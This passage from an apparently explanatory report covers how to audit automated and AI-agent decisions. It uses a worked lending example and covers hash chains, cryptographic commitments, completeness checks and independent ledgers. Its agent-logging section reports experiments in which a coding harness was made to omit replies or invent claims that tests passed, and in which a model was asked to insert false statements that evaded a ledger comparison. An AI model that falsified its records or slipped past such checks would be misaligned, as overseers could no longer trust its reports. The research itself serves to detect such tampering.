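Nakajima applies this to whole agents. The log stores every response from a model or tool under a hash of the full request, and replay supplies the stored response when the same request comes up. In one demonstration, an agent researched three companies as investments, making 103 model calls and producing 671 events. Replaying such a run requires no new model calls, only disk space for the responses. Replay shows what the system did with each response, but not whether the model would give the same response again.

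Running the agent again may not reproduce the steps behind the original decision. According to *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), an agent that investigates transactions can reach the same decision through different tool calls. The difference may be harmless, as when two independent lookups happen in a different order, or it may mean that the agent consulted different information. If a tool's data has changed since the original run, the new run doesn't show how the agent handled the original data. A lender that queries the credit bureau again in December gets the bureau's December data, which may differ from what the engine received in March.

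The arrangement of the records matters as well. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 records of agents developing financial strategies. A language model acted as auditor and had to find requested evidence within a fixed number of lookups:

| What the auditor received | Evidence found | Runs replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files arranged by stage, with links | 100.0% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files without that arrangement | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
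| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

Both results came from the same files, so the second does not show that the files lacked the necessary information. A patient person with unlimited lookups might have done better. But auditors also have limited time, and a log that stores everything unsorted may be of little use to them.

### What the *Brain API* comparison measured

*Brain API* (September 2026) describes a "decision artifact" that records the options the system considered, the policy result for each, the reasons for rejection and the final choice. This full record contained enough information to answer all six of the paper's auditor questions, while an ordinary admission log contained enough for two. Alexander Chernov, the paper's sole author, designed both the artifact and the questions, but the rules and sample cases came from the public Kubernetes library.

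The record alone was enough to re-derive all ten decisions tested. For each decision, the test took the highest-ranked option that had passed the policy check and confirmed that the system had chosen it. Whether a decision can be re-derived depends less on Chernov's judgment than the other questions do.

However, the test does not check whether the recorded policy results are correct. If the engine had wrongly passed an option, the re-derivation would still have succeeded. Similarly, a reviewer at the lender could confirm that the refusal followed from "R2 evaluated, not fired" without checking whether R2 should have fired. That check requires the inputs and the text of the rule.

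The prototype's records also did not meet the paper's own definition of a decision artifact. They identified the request but left out its parameters and the surrounding conditions, and they gave the policy version only inside the text of a violation. A record can evidently cover all six questions and still lack fields that an auditor needs.

### Records about the rules and the model

The entry for 12 March records version 4 of the rules and version 2.3 of the model, but not who approved either or who set the limit at 0.12. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping such information in a second kind of record, which follows a model from the selection of its data to its use.

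In one hypothetical case, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings it had, and who authorised them. In many organisations, this information is scattered across configuration files, development tools and emails.

The proposed trail records technical events, such as the start of training, a test, a release or a change of settings. It also records three kinds of human decision. An approval permits something, such as using a dataset or releasing a model. A risk waiver allows a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement by a responsible person, for example that testing is complete. The record of each decision includes the person responsible, the reasons or statement, the models or data covered, and any conditions and supporting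 documents.

Shared identifiers link these events, and the lender could use them to link its decision entries too. An auditor could then trace the refusal to model version 2.3, and that version to its test results and approval. If the lender had released the model on 1 March but approved it on 5 March, an auditor could not find the problem from the individual decision entries alone.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program to show that existing software can produce such a trail. They have not yet studied how auditors use it. They acknowledge that the trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. For example, a rise in refusals after a model change may have come from the change or from a different group of applicants.

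### The price of a fuller log

Recording decisions usually adds little time. Nian and colleagues (April 2026) measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive tool calls through Aegis, a program that checks and records an agent's actions before they happen. The delay stayed within 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so the user would not notice the delay.

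The 8.3-millisecond figure covers both checking and recording each call, so it doesn't measure the delay from logging alone. It also comes from the researchers' own tool. The same delay could matter more for a system without a language model. The policy engine in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* decides in less than 10 microseconds, so an extra 8.3 milliseconds would make each decision roughly a thousand times slower.

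Storage is a bigger concern for busy systems. Ojewale and colleagues expect continuous use to generate millions of records. Open Policy Agent lets operators cap log events per second and discards any above the cap. Operators can also write rules that exclude whole classes of decision. One example in the manual leaves out every allowed request of a certain kind. If the lender did this with approvals, it would lose the entries that could reveal a loan R1 should have blocked.

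*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* suggests capturing more detail where the risk is higher, such as for high-impact decisions, conflicting recommendations or repeated failures. This is sensible for supporting material such as long discussions between agents. It works badly for the basic entry, because supporting a claim about every refusal in March requires a record of each one.

Privacy is the strongest argument for recording less. A full loan entry shows anyone who can read the log a person's income, debts and predicted chance of default. Nian and colleagues accept that detailed records can conflict with data-protection principles that require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, but they offer no worked-out solution.

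Open Policy Agent can remove or replace chosen fields before it uploads an entry, and the entry then lists the fields it changed. In the manual's example, it removes a password and a social security number. An auditor doesn't need these if no rule depends on them. But if the lender removed the debt ratio, nobody could replay R1 from the log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that records distinguish information withheld under a policy from information that the system never captured. An auditor can request access only to the withheld information.

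A sensible compromise is for the lender to log the values that the rules use and store the supporting documents elsewhere. For R1, that means logging the ratio of 35% but not three months of bank statements. Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar division, in which the main trail holds hashes and redacted summaries and points to fuller records under stricter access controls. A hash can confirm that a stored payslip is the one the lender used, but nobody can recalculate the ratio from it. The lender therefore has to keep the payslip for as long as it wants to be able to prove that the 35% was right.

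Logs also raise privacy concerns for employees. Naming the officer behind every confirmation could turn a log into a tool for monitoring staff, and Ojewale and colleagues want access to such records to be limited and logged. They do not specify how long organisations should keep the records. If the lender deletes its entries after six months and an applicant complains after a year, it will probably be impossible to tell whether the refusal followed R2.

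## Showing that the log is unaltered and complete

Suppose the lender gives an auditor its March entries in December. The auditor can replay every recorded refusal, but the lender has had nine months to edit the entries, and it may have left some decisions out from the start. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the engine wrote them, and it is complete if every decision in scope has an entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make. That claim combines two properties that need different evidence, because cryptography gives good evidence of integrity but almost none of completeness.

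### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the text of the entry together with the hash of the entry before it. With H for the hash function, three entries give:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Here is such a chain for three of the lender's decisions. The hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

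| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application 501, score 0.08, approved | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Application 502, score 0.15, approved | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | Application 503, score 0.10, approved | b40a | 92df |

Entry 2 records a breach of R3, which requires a refusal when the score is above 0.12. To hide the breach, someone at the lender changes the score to 0.11. The edited entry's hash is 3e88, but entry 3 still lists entry 2's hash as b40a. An auditor who recalculates the chain finds the mismatch.

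However, the lender can recalculate the chain too. It puts 3e88 into entry 3, works out a new hash for that entry, say c517, and has a consistent chain again. A computer can repeat this for thousands of later entries in very little time.

An outside checkpoint prevents this. Each evening, the lender sends its latest hash to a party it does not control, such as a public timestamping service. If that party holds 92df and the lender's chain ends in c517, the lender has rewritten something. One hash is enough to protect all the earlier entries, because each hash depends on the ones before it. The checkpoint also exposes a lender that deletes entry 3 and presents only the first two, which would pass verification without it. But the lender can rewrite the day's entries until the evening. More frequent checkpoints shorten this period but, as *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* notes, cost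 more.

The signer creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A signature on entry 2 shows that someone with the lender's key signed exactly that text, so the lender would find it hard to disown the entry later. However, the lender can still edit the entry and sign it again.

| Mechanism | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
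| Hash | The entry matches a hash recorded earlier | Whether the entry was true |
| Hash chain | The entries fit together in their stated order | Whether someone rewrote the whole chain |
| Signature | Someone with a particular key signed this text | Whether the signer was honest or the key stolen |
| Outside checkpoint | The entries existed in this form by a certain time | When the events happened, and whether any are missing |

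These guarantees cover only the fields that go into the hash. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a chained log whose hashes covered each entry's writer, position, type and content, but not its time. Anyone with permission to edit that log could have changed the times without breaking the chain. In the lender's log, the same gap would leave the evidence for R2 open to tampering, because R2 depends on whether the officer's decision came before the letter.

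### Proving that one secret policy produced every decision

The lender also needs to show that it did not change its rules after seeing the applications. It could publish the rules in advance, but it may not want applicants to know the exact limit or how the model works. Tax authorities have a stronger reason for secrecy, since people who know what triggers an audit can avoid it.

Kroll and colleagues propose a cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope. The lender combines its policy file with a secret random number, calculates a short string from the two, and publishes the string in a newspaper. Nobody can work out the policy from the string, and the lender cannot later find a different policy that produces it. Without the random number, anyone who knew the rest of the file could try limits of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 until the string matched. To open the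 commitment, the lender gives a court the policy and the random number, and the court checks that they produce the published string.

This satisfies the court but not an applicant, who never sees inside the envelope. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can convince the applicant as well. In the standard teaching example, two millionaires want the richer one to pay for lunch, and such a proof lets them find out who is richer without either disclosing how much they have.

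For each decision, the lender would publish three commitments:

- A, to the policy
- B, to the applicant's data
- C, to the result

The lender would add a zero-knowledge proof that applying the policy in A to the data in B gives the result in C. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the policy, the data or the result. If A is the same for every decision, one policy produced them all. If the lender published A before the first application arrived, it could not have adjusted the policy to favour or harm anyone in particular. A refused applicant would know that the committed policy led to the refusal, but not what the policy was.

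The same technique can prove selected facts about a secret policy. For example, the software can calculate a credit score twice, with the applicant's gender reversed the second time, and the lender can prove that the two scores were equal.

According to Kroll and colleagues, many US jurisdictions require officials to certify voting software before an election, but polling places have often used updated, uncertified versions. If officials had to prove that they ran the version they had committed to, a late substitution would be obvious.

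Commitments alone do not stop a dishonest authority from publishing a meaningless string that no policy fits, or from destroying the random number needed to open a real commitment. Everyone would then know that the authority had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. A court could assume the worst, as US courts may do when a party destroys evidence. Requiring a zero-knowledge proof at the time of each decision avoids the problem, because the authority cannot produce a valid proof from a meaningless string. The paper acknowledges that these methods can be inefficient for some applications.

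They also don't show that the authority considered the right cases. The paper's main example is the US visa lottery, which awards 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The State Department could commit to its software and to all the applications, then prove that the announced winners follow from them. But an official could add an invented applicant and, if it won, give the visa to anyone. Proving that the list contains every real applicant and nobody else is a separate, harder problem, and the paper refers readers to research on secure voting.

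### Protecting the authority from false accusations

Joshua Kroll had set out a detailed version of this scheme in his 2015 doctoral thesis, which analysed it informally and considered only cheating by the authority. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) reports that later analysis found a flaw that let anyone subject to a decision falsely accuse the authority.

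For example, an applicant tells the lender that she earns 2,000 euros a month. The lender refuses her, and she claims that she entered 4,000. If nothing proves which figure she sent, an outsider cannot tell whether she is lying or the lender changed her data, so even an honest lender could not defend itself.

In their repair, both sides sign their messages, so neither can invent a message from the other. The applicant also signs her own commitment to her data, and the lender places the signed commitment in a public log next to the zero-knowledge proof. If she later claims to have entered 4,000, the claim fails because her commitment opens only to 2,000. The public does not see her income if she never complains.

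An alternative repair replaces the lender's commitment B with the applicant's commitment inside the proof. Künnemann and colleagues used automatic proof software to confirm that under either repair, the procedure for judging complaints blames exactly those whose cheating caused a violation. One check took about two hours and the other half an hour. The checks left out random choices, so they do not cover lotteries.

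A newspaper or an oversight body could act as judge, using the public log and the complaint. However, if the log is unusable or does not match the complaint, the judge needs an independent way to check whether the result was correct, which an outsider is unlikely to have when the policy is secret. The authority can also stall by publishing an invalid proof, because the applicant's side of the procedure then stops before it reaches a complaint.

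### Why a self-written log cannot show that nothing is missing

All these techniques protect only entries that exist. If the lender approves a loan in breach of R3 and never logs the approval, its hash chain and all its published proofs still verify.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that this problem cannot be solved using the log alone. The proof compares two possible histories of the same month. In one, an agent sends two emails, a and b, each with a valid approval. In the other, the agent also sends a third email, c, which nobody approved, and leaves it out of its log.

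The log lists a and b in both histories, and the signatures and hashes are also the same because the software calculates them from the entries it receives. An outside checkpoint doesn't help either, since it holds only the hash of a log that never contained c.

Any rule for deciding from this log whether every email had approval gets the same input in both histories, so it must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be false in the history with c, and "contradicted" would be false in the history without it. A rule that never gives a false verdict must therefore return "undecidable". A better auditor or model would not change this result.

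Numbering the entries reveals a missing one only if someone or something other than the agent assigns the numbers. An agent that numbers its own entries can omit one and number the rest consecutively. If the lender's web portal numbers each application before the engine receives it, a jump from 501 to 503 in the log shows that an entry is missing. But then the evidence comes from the portal, which keeps its own record.

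Real logs can also contain invented entries. The proof assumes they don't, so a self-written log is even weaker evidence than the proof implies. The proof also doesn't show that every independent record is enough. If some emails can bypass the mail gateway, the gateway's log cannot show that the agent's log is complete.

### What AI agents record today

Dai and colleagues searched the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None kept one. Thirteen had nothing similar, and the other three kept append-only logs that the framework itself wrote. One of these logs included a checksum, but the framework calculated that too.

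Language models did this checking and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company also found no such record and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. It gave partial credit on the other one, where the first model gave none, and people who rejudged that case agreed with the first model. People also rechecked 33 of the first model's verdicts on other features and agreed with 26. This was just short of the researchers' 80% target, so they based no claims on those features.

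They then tested whether a hash chain would expose a harness that writes false records. They added a hash chain to aider, an AI coding assistant, and made aider falsify its records in 28 runs. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a fabricated paragraph in which the model reported that it had re-run the tests and they had all passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records, because aider had calculated it from the false text.

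Logs also omitted events when no one had interfered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call (such as an instruction to run a command or edit a file) per reply. If a reply contains more than one, SWE-agent rejects it and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, its records of 19 out of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 were missing tool calls.

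Many of these gaps are probably harmless, since SWE-agent never carried out the rejected calls. But they would matter for a rule about what an agent attempts, because the record would not show that an agent had tried to read a forbidden file in a rejected reply. Of the 365 records that the researchers had not altered, they found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader had no way to tell these from the sound records.

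### Whether a careful reader can spot a false record

The same researchers tested whether people or models could detect altered records by reading them. In each of 115 records, they removed, changed or invented one detail. A typical change turned a failed test into a passed one. They refined their method until a model shown both versions side by side could no longer identify the altered one significantly more often than chance, although a second company's model still identified it 61% of the time.

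Three models then read the original and altered records in separate sessions. Twenty people also took part, with three judging each record.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but largely because it flagged so many records. Sonnet had the fewest false alarms. But at these rates, if an auditor gave Sonnet 100 records of which 10 were altered, it would detect about five of the 10 and wrongly flag about five of the other 90.

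The models were much better at identifying what had happened, correctly naming the software fault that the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But when they had to quote passages supporting their answers and say which ones rested on something other than the agent's own words, they overestimated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. An accurate summary from such a model is therefore not evidence that it has checked the record.

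Stronger models might notice more contradictions, but omissions often create none. For example, when asked directly whether each aider record was faithful, Sonnet flagged all 14 false records with the invented paragraph but only seven of the 14 with a missing reply. It also flagged five of 13 honest records.

### Adding a second writer

A second writer is a party or component outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues built one for agents. A harness has to contact the model, and it has to run programs and change files to get anything done. They recorded events at both points in a separate ledger. In the strictest test, the harness could not write to the ledger and could reach the model only through the recording program. In the earlier tests, a harness could have added entries to the ledger, although none did.

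They compared the two records in both directions. Text found only in the ledger indicated an omission, and text found only in the harness's record indicated an invention or a change. The comparison looks for matching text, so it requires no judgment about meaning, but it does need a short list of exemptions for messages that a harness legitimately writes itself.

For the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before making 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. They then altered copies of 66 of the records. The two comparisons caught 64 of the alterations: all 19 additions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 omissions. The search for additions and changes flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions flagged 15, but in each case SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

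An earlier test on different records caught 109 of 115 alterations. However, using only the exemptions chosen beforehand, the search for inventions wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. It flagged one after the researchers had seen these records and added more exemptions. An organisation that introduces a second writer will probably get many false alarms until it has learned the quirks of its log format.

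The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add false statements that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the comparison checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence. A stricter version, which let each ledger entry account for only one sentence, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

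A harness could try to defeat the ledger by giving the model false information too. In a further experiment, altered software changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the harness's record. The ledger's copy of the conversation therefore contained the same false results, but the ledger also held each program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. These codes revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. An organisation that recorded only the conversation with the model would have missed it.

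This is strong evidence that the approach works for coding agents, but the study was small. It covered five harnesses and 14 software tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes, and one organisation ran everything. The main results also assume that this organisation is honest, since it could rewrite its own ledger. The researchers partly addressed this by checking the ledger against the copies that the model's provider keeps. They retrieved all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched exactly. This check is unavailable where the provider keeps no copies.

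### Counting the missing decisions

Other organisations already hold records of the lender's decisions, so the lender does not need a special ledger. An outside firm sends its letters, a credit bureau receives its queries, and a bank pays out its loans. An auditor can start from one of these records and look for the matching entries in the decision log. Financial auditors use the same method when they trace third-party confirmations into a company's books.

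*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* expresses the result as a coverage ratio:

C = M / N

An auditor can measure the log's completeness as the ratio M/N, where N is the number of events that should have an entry and M is the number of those events for which the auditor finds one. N must come from outside the log. If the auditor counts N from the log itself, both numbers omit the events with missing entries, and the ratio is always 100%.

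Suppose the lender's log has 10,000 entries for a certain period, and the firm that sends its letters dispatched 10,012 decision letters. If every entry matches a different letter, the ratio is:

C = 10,000 / 10,012 = 99.88%

Twelve decisions therefore have no explanation in the log. The engine may have failed to write the entries, an employee may have decided the cases by hand, or someone may have deliberately removed the entries.

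The percentage is weak evidence of whether the lender followed its rules, because it would be the same if the lender had bypassed officer review for exactly 12 large refusals and hidden them. The list of 12 is more useful, because the auditor can ask for those letters. If all of them are approvals, they have no bearing on R2. If some are refusals of more than 50,000 euros, the separate review log may still show that an officer decided them first. Until the auditor settles those cases, the claim that every large refusal had a review is undecidable, unless another case has already contradicted it.

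The auditor must match individual decisions rather than just compare totals. If 10,012 letters were sent, a log with 10,012 entries could include 12 duplicates and lack entries for 12 letters. Comparing totals would give a completeness of 100%, while matching application numbers would give 99.88%. Checking each log entry against the letters would also reveal entries for decisions that never led to a letter.

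Even a genuine 100% covers only the decisions in the outside record. If staff refused some applicants by telephone, the dispatch firm would know nothing about them. The auditor could look for these cases by comparing the log with the web portal's list of applications, but that would miss anyone staff turned away before they applied.

### Entries lost by accident

Missing entries may simply be the result of a software fault. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a control system that recorded an agent's actions in a single file. When actions happened one after another, the system recorded every step. When several programs wrote to the file at once, it lost entries:

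| Programs writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

Making the programs take turns with a file lock and confirming that each entry had reached the disk prevented any loss in every repeated test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. These rates come from one program on one machine, so other systems may lose far fewer entries or none.

Ordinary testing can miss this fault. A lender that tested its log with one application at a time would see a perfect record, then lose entries on its busiest days. At the highest rate in the table, it would lose more than 3,000 of 10,000 decisions. A hash chain calculated from the surviving entries would still verify. Jing's test also produced 12 damaged lines, and the software reading the file skipped such lines without warning unless a separate check counted them.

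Accidental faults can do as much harm as fraud. In Britain's Horizon scandal, faulty accounting software led to hundreds of sub-postmasters being wrongly convicted. The lender could catch lost entries early by testing its log with many applications at once and calculating the coverage ratio every day.

### What a second writer still cannot see

A second writer records only what passes through it. In the agent study, the output of the last program in a run never went back to the model, so the ledger recorded the program's exit code but not the text of its output. One of the two alterations that the strictest test missed was in output of this kind. The search for invented text also skipped instructions that the harness itself had written to the model, because no independent record could confirm them. A harness built to exploit this gap could put false text in those instructions.

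The dispatch firm sees even less. It can show that a refusal letter went out, but not whether the score was 0.15 or which rules fired. If the lender's engine recorded 0.15 when the model had returned 0.11, every letter would still match a log entry. Detecting that error requires a second record, made where the score leaves the model. If the applicant's payslips were forged, both records would contain the same wrong income.

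The two writers also need to be independent in practice. If the same administrator can edit both the decision log and the review log, one dishonest person can make them match. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* suggests that small organisations use separate keys, outside audit services or observers with read-only access.

A second record also creates another store of personal data. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that it hold only the fields needed to reach a verdict. The lender's completeness check requires only an application number, the type of letter and the time of dispatch, so the dispatch firm does not need to keep anyone's income or score.

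## Checking logged decisions against the rule

The lender's log for March 2026 has 10,000 entries, and an auditor must check whether those decisions followed version 4 of the rules. Most of the work is mechanical. The auditor identifies which version governed each decision, reruns every decision based on deterministic rules, compares the results with the log, and checks the logged approvals against the system where people gave them. The auditor then investigates the short list of remaining exceptions one by one.

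### Replaying the month

Using the wrong policy version produces false alarms. Suppose version 3 had a limit of 0.15 in R3 and still governs applications received before 1 March. The lender correctly approved an application received on 27 February with a score of 0.13, but a replay under version 4, which has a limit of 0.12, would show a breach. To keep the example simple, assume version 4 governs all 10,000 entries.

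The auditor then runs each entry's recorded amount, debt ratio and score through the rules. A computer can quickly do this for the whole month, so there is no reason to take a sample. The comparison should cover the status of each rule as well as the result. According to *Replayable Financial Agents*, comparing only an agent's final answers can miss a change in how it reached them. Similarly, the lender would refuse an applicant with a debt ratio of 45% and a score of 0.15 even if R1 had stopped working, because R3 still applies.

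The auditor also needs separate code, based on the text of version 4, to test whether the lender followed the written rule. A replay with the lender's own code tests only whether the log matches that code. If the lender coded R2 with a limit of 500,000 euros instead of 50,000, the replay will reproduce every result, including the wrong ones.

If a decision depends on a hosted language model, rerunning it may give a different result for reasons unrelated to any rule. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a method for tracing an agent's failure to a particular step, therefore reports the share of actions that match on replay instead of assuming they all will. A match rate of 97% would not mean that the 3% of actions that didn't match broke a rule.

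### The 640 large refusals

Replay cannot show whether R2 was followed, because R2 depends on something a person did. The auditor lists every refused application for more than 50,000 euros and finds 640. The auditor selects them by amount and result, not by entries marked "R2 fired", because a fault that stopped R2 from firing would leave the affected cases off that list. The auditor then searches the reviewers' own case system for an officer's decision on each application, made before the letter went out, and finds one for 637 of them and none for the other three.

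If the review log is complete up to the time of each letter, the three refusals broke R2 and contradict the claim that a person reviewed every large refusal. If the case system lost its records for the days in question, the claim is undecidable. The causes may also differ from case to case:

| Application | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2207 | Letter sent on 9 March; the review log is complete and holds no decision | Breach of R2 |
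| 4815 | Letter sent on 17 March; the review log for 16 and 17 March is lost | Undecidable |
| 7730 | An officer's decision on the same applicant and amount, filed under 7703 an hour before the letter | R2 followed; clerical error |

In this version, application 2207 contradicts the claim. Without 2207, application 4815 would leave the claim undecidable. Even if all three applications had turned out like 7730, the auditor would have to account for the 12 letters without log entries before supporting the claim.

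The lender could truthfully report that it found a matching review for 99.5% of large refusals (637 of 640). But R2 allows no exceptions, so this percentage does not show that the lender followed it, nor does it help the applicant in case 2207. The percentage would rise to 99.97% if the lender also counted the 9,360 decisions to which R2 does not apply.

A lender that expects occasional failures can make a weaker claim in advance, for instance that officers reviewed at least 97% of large refusals. The March records would support that claim even if all 12 unlogged letters were unreviewed large refusals, because officers would still have reviewed 637 of 652, or 97.7%.

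### Aligning the log with the permitted steps

R2 requires two events to happen in a certain order, and many business processes have dozens of such requirements. Process mining, the study of business processes through their event logs, includes a method for checking these requirements, called conformance checking. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes the inputs as a log and a model of the permitted process, and the output as showing where and how each case departs from the model.

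*Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) considers alignment the state of the art. An alignment adds steps to the record of a case, or removes them, until the record fits the model. Suppose the officer decided one large refusal only after the letter had gone out:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | score | propose refusal | ≫ | send letter | officer decides |
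| Model | score | propose refusal | officer decides | send letter | ≫ |

The symbol ≫ marks a gap. *Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes* (Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma, 2026) calls a column with the same step in both rows a synchronous move. The gap in the log row means the model required a decision at that point and the log has none. The gap in the model row means the log contains a step the model does not permit there.

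If every gap counts equally, the software looks for the alignment with the fewest gaps. This one has two, but so does another that keeps the officer's decision in place and treats the letter as the misplaced step. Both alignments show a departure from the model, and R2 was broken in either case, but they can't determine whether the officer was late or the letter was early.

The model has to come from the written policy. Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma derive theirs from past logs, which suits their purpose of predicting the next steps in a running case. But if the lender's officers had often skipped reviews, a model derived from the lender's logs could include skipping them as normal practice.

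Comparing two timestamps is simpler than alignment for a single rule such as R2, but alignment is more useful for long processes, including those run by agents. *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) applied conformance checking to 371 logged cases in which language-model agents handled orders for a coffee shop, and found steps that the ordering agent had omitted. Conformance software can also combine all deviations into one score for the whole log, but a high score has the same weakness as the lender's 99.5%.

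### Results other than pass and fail

A checker that returns only "pass" or "fail" has to give some result for a 20,000-euro application under R2, and a "pass" would inflate the lender's compliance rate. Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-support system applied to Law*, describe a checker with more options. It covers EU rules on how law-enforcement agencies may use personal data, and it encodes each rule as two tests: whether the rule applies to a situation, and whether the situation meets its conditions. Apart from a clear answer, it can return three results:

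- "Outside scope" means that no rule applies.
- "Undecided" means that at least one rule applies, but the situation as described does not meet the conditions of any. The program asks the user for missing facts, using the rules that came closest to being met.
- "Contradictory" means that the situation satisfies rules with conflicting consequences, such as a permission and a prohibition. The program asks the user which should prevail and refers the conflict to an expert, since the likeliest cause is a coding error or a missing exception.

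But default rules can hide missing information. Under the EU directive, an agency may process sensitive data such as health records only if this is strictly necessary, safeguards exist, and one of three grounds applies, such as authorisation by law. The checker forbids the processing by default and treats these conditions as an exception. If the user forgets to enter a legal authorisation, the checker reports that the processing is prohibited, even though the authorisation may exist. The same design applied to R2 would wrongly report application 4815 as a breach.

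Automatic checks also miss violations when the necessary facts are buried in conversation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's provider deposits money and pays a user if a program finds a broken promise in the agent's records. On three benchmarks, the program found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. After the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and important actions in structured fields, that share rose to 79.8%, while the false-positive rate went from 6.7% to 7.4%.

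Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when violations are rare. If 20 of the lender's 10,000 decisions broke a rule, a checker with the better set of figures would flag about 16 of them and about 740 correct decisions. Benchmarks can hide this problem because violations are common in them. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), human reviewers found violations in 286 of 300 records of deliberately risky tasks.

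### Sampling what nobody can replay

Suppose the lender also requires every decision letter to give reasons that an ordinary customer can understand. The log has no field that shows whether a letter does this, so someone has to read the letters. Reading all 10,000 would take a long time, so the auditor reads 300 chosen at random and finds no violations.

If a share p of all letters broke the rule, the chance of finding none in n random letters would be about (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

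(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Finding no violations in a sample of 300 letters is good evidence that no more than about 1% of all the letters broke the rule. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives this approximate upper limit. But 1% of 10,000 letters is 100, so the sample doesn't show that every letter complied, and as many as about 100 could still have broken the rule.

Suppose that 20 letters broke the rule. A sample of 300 takes 3% of the total, so each bad letter has a 97% chance of being left out. The chance that all 20 are left out, and the auditor finds nothing wrong, is about 0.97²⁰, or 54%.

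| Letters that broke the rule | Chance that a sample of 300 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | about 300 |
| 20 | 54% | about 1,400 |
| 1 | 97% | 9,500 |

The last row shows why sampling can refute a claim about every decision but can rarely support one. The lender could instead claim that at least 99% of its letters complied, which the clean sample would support at the 95% level. This calculation is valid only if the auditor draws the sample from a complete list, without the lender influencing the choice. Picking suspicious-looking letters may find more violations, but it makes the calculation invalid.

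### How well models and people judge

The auditor could give the letters to a language model, and operators of AI agents already use models to judge whether their agents behaved correctly. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested this on agents that served airline and retail customers under written policies. Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations. They agreed 65% of the time on whether the agent had complied with the policy, and 74% of the time after meeting to settle what compliance meant. Im estimated that answering "compliant" every time would match their final labels in about 69% of all conversations. None of the four automatic methods in the main comparison did better.

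In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed a customer's records when it should not have, for instance by cancelling a reservation when the policy did not allow it. The table shows how different checkers handled these 11 conversations and 55 others in which the agent did everything right.

| Checker | Forbidden changes caught, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
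| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, with the policy | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy | 11 | 40 |
| Simple rule check | 11 | 2 |

The rule check covered only whether the task called for a change and whether the agent made one. Its perfect score is partly true by definition, because all 11 cases were changes that the task did not call for. It also missed 25 conversations in which a change was due but the agent got the content or timing wrong. Still, it needed only one fact about each task in advance, and no judge scored comparably on both columns.

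The judge in *PROBE* was far too strict. It applied the four rules on which the paper's two human labellers had almost always agreed. All four were for a flight-booking agent. The judge matched the labellers' shared verdict in only 39.6% of cases. It flagged 77% of cases as violations, compared with the labellers' 20%, and made 121 false alarms and four misses. On the rule that customers must confirm a change before the agent makes it, every flag was wrong.

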